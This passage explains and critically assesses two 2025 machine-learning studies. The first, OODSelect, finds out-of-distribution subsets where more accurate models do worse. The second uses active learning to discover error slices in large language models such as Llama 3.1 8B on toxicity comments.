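When researchers test many models on data from a new source, such as a hospital that supplied no training images, the models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually do better on the new data too. Some take this as evidence that spurious features matter little in practice, since one would expect the opposite if the better models owed their lead to shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can hold for the new data as a whole but reverse in large parts of it.

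Their method, OODSelect, looks for those parts:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the familiar sources.
2. Record which examples from the new source each model gets right.
3. Choose S of these examples so that accuracy on them has the lowest possible correlation, across models, with accuracy on the familiar data.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each new example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient steps to minimise

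correlation(familiar accuracy, weighted accuracy on the new examples) + λ × (S − the sum of s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The method transforms the accuracies before calculating the correlation, to stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method and 20% to measure the final correlation. A subset of examples that only fitted quirks of the first group of models should therefore fail on the last group.

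For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New data | Examples | Correlation, all | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
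| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The researchers say that rank correlations do not change their conclusions, but the sign flips for hospital 5 and the sketches. A smaller subset of 15,000 tissue images from hospital 5 does have a clearly negative rank correlation (−0.71). There is little evidence of a reversal for the sketches at any size.

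Random subsets of the same data still showed a strong positive correlation in most cases, so sampling doesn't explain the reversal. The pattern also held, though more weakly, when the team chose the chest X-rays with one family of network designs and tested them with another.

A subset on which more accurate models do worse overall can still include many examples on which they do better. Suppose model A is right on 70% of the images in each of two new groups, one of 200 images and one of 800. Model B, which is more accurate on familiar data, is right on 40% of the first group and 90% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 80%, compared with 70% for A. In a subset made up of the first group and 250 images from the second, A is right on 315 images and B on 305. B is therefore less accurate on the subset, even though it does better on the 250 added images, which make up more than half of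 it. For the same reason, the 77% for chest X-rays is an upper limit on how much of the data shows the reversal, and the true share could be much smaller.

Mislabelled images could also contribute. A better model recognises the true class more often, so it disagrees with wrong labels more often and scores lower on those images. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that general difficulty, including label noise, can't explain their results, because the most often misclassified images usually gave correlations near zero. This comparison doesn't rule out that explanation, because accuracy hardly varies on images that nearly every model gets wrong, so it can't correlate with anything.

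The claim that the subsets are coherent also has only weak support. One piece of evidence is that subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict. This shows that the method keeps choosing the same images, but not that a person would see what they share. Among the chest X-rays, a category of less common conditions of the lung's lining made up 61% of all the new films and 68% of the subset, a real but small difference. The team also had language and vision-language models describe the differences, but the results were poor, with one description calling the everyday photographs in VLCS "x-ray or radiographic".

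With those reservations, the results suggest that reversals like the one researchers deliberately created in DISC's ISIC test also occur in data as collected. The method is more useful to people who build benchmarks than to a developer with a single model, because it needs hundreds or thousands of models and returns a list of examples, not a rule for recognising new ones. The team has published its lists so that others can test models on them. Vision-language models that hadn't been trained specifically for these tasks didn't show the reversal on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't show such models to be robust, since the images treated as familiar and those treated as new may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar.

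### Labelling a suspected slice

In the methods so far, people mostly interpret the slices after the algorithm has finished. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, propose involving a person during the search. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London. A developer might suspect that the model places cold cities too far north and want to find more errors of the same kind.

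The procedure trains a small classifier on a few examples labelled as inside or outside the suspected slice. It then selects the example about which the classifier is least certain, obtains a label for it and retrains. It would select an example with a 52% probability of belonging to the slice before one with a 98% probability, because the first example's label should improve the classifier more.

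Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. They used the dataset's existing labels in place of a live annotator. Some slices concerned the people mentioned, such as women or Christians, and others readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness.

The next table gives the best results for the "disagree" slice. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The percentages of labels are calculated from the reported pool sizes of about 12,500 comments.

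| Input to the slice classifier | Slice classifier | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Neural network | 250 (2%) | 85.8% |
| Embeddings | Support vector machine | 3,500 (28%) | 81.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Neural network | 1,460 (12%) | 82.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Support vector machine | 1,000 (8%) | 83.0% |

According to the paper's summary, 2–10% of the available labels are needed, but two of these four set-ups needed more. The best result also required careful tuning, which would be hard for a developer with only 250 labels. With the support vector machine, a few hundred labels were enough for the slices about women and Christians, probably because particular words identify those comments. Performance on the slices for disagreement and sadness improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels. On the "disagree" slice, choosing uncertain examples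 worked better than choosing examples at random.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "not in the slice" would score 80%. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether Llama makes more toxicity errors on any of these slices, so the experiment shows only how many labels it takes to recognise a category of comments. The procedure also needs examples of the slice, so a developer would first have to notice the failure some other way.
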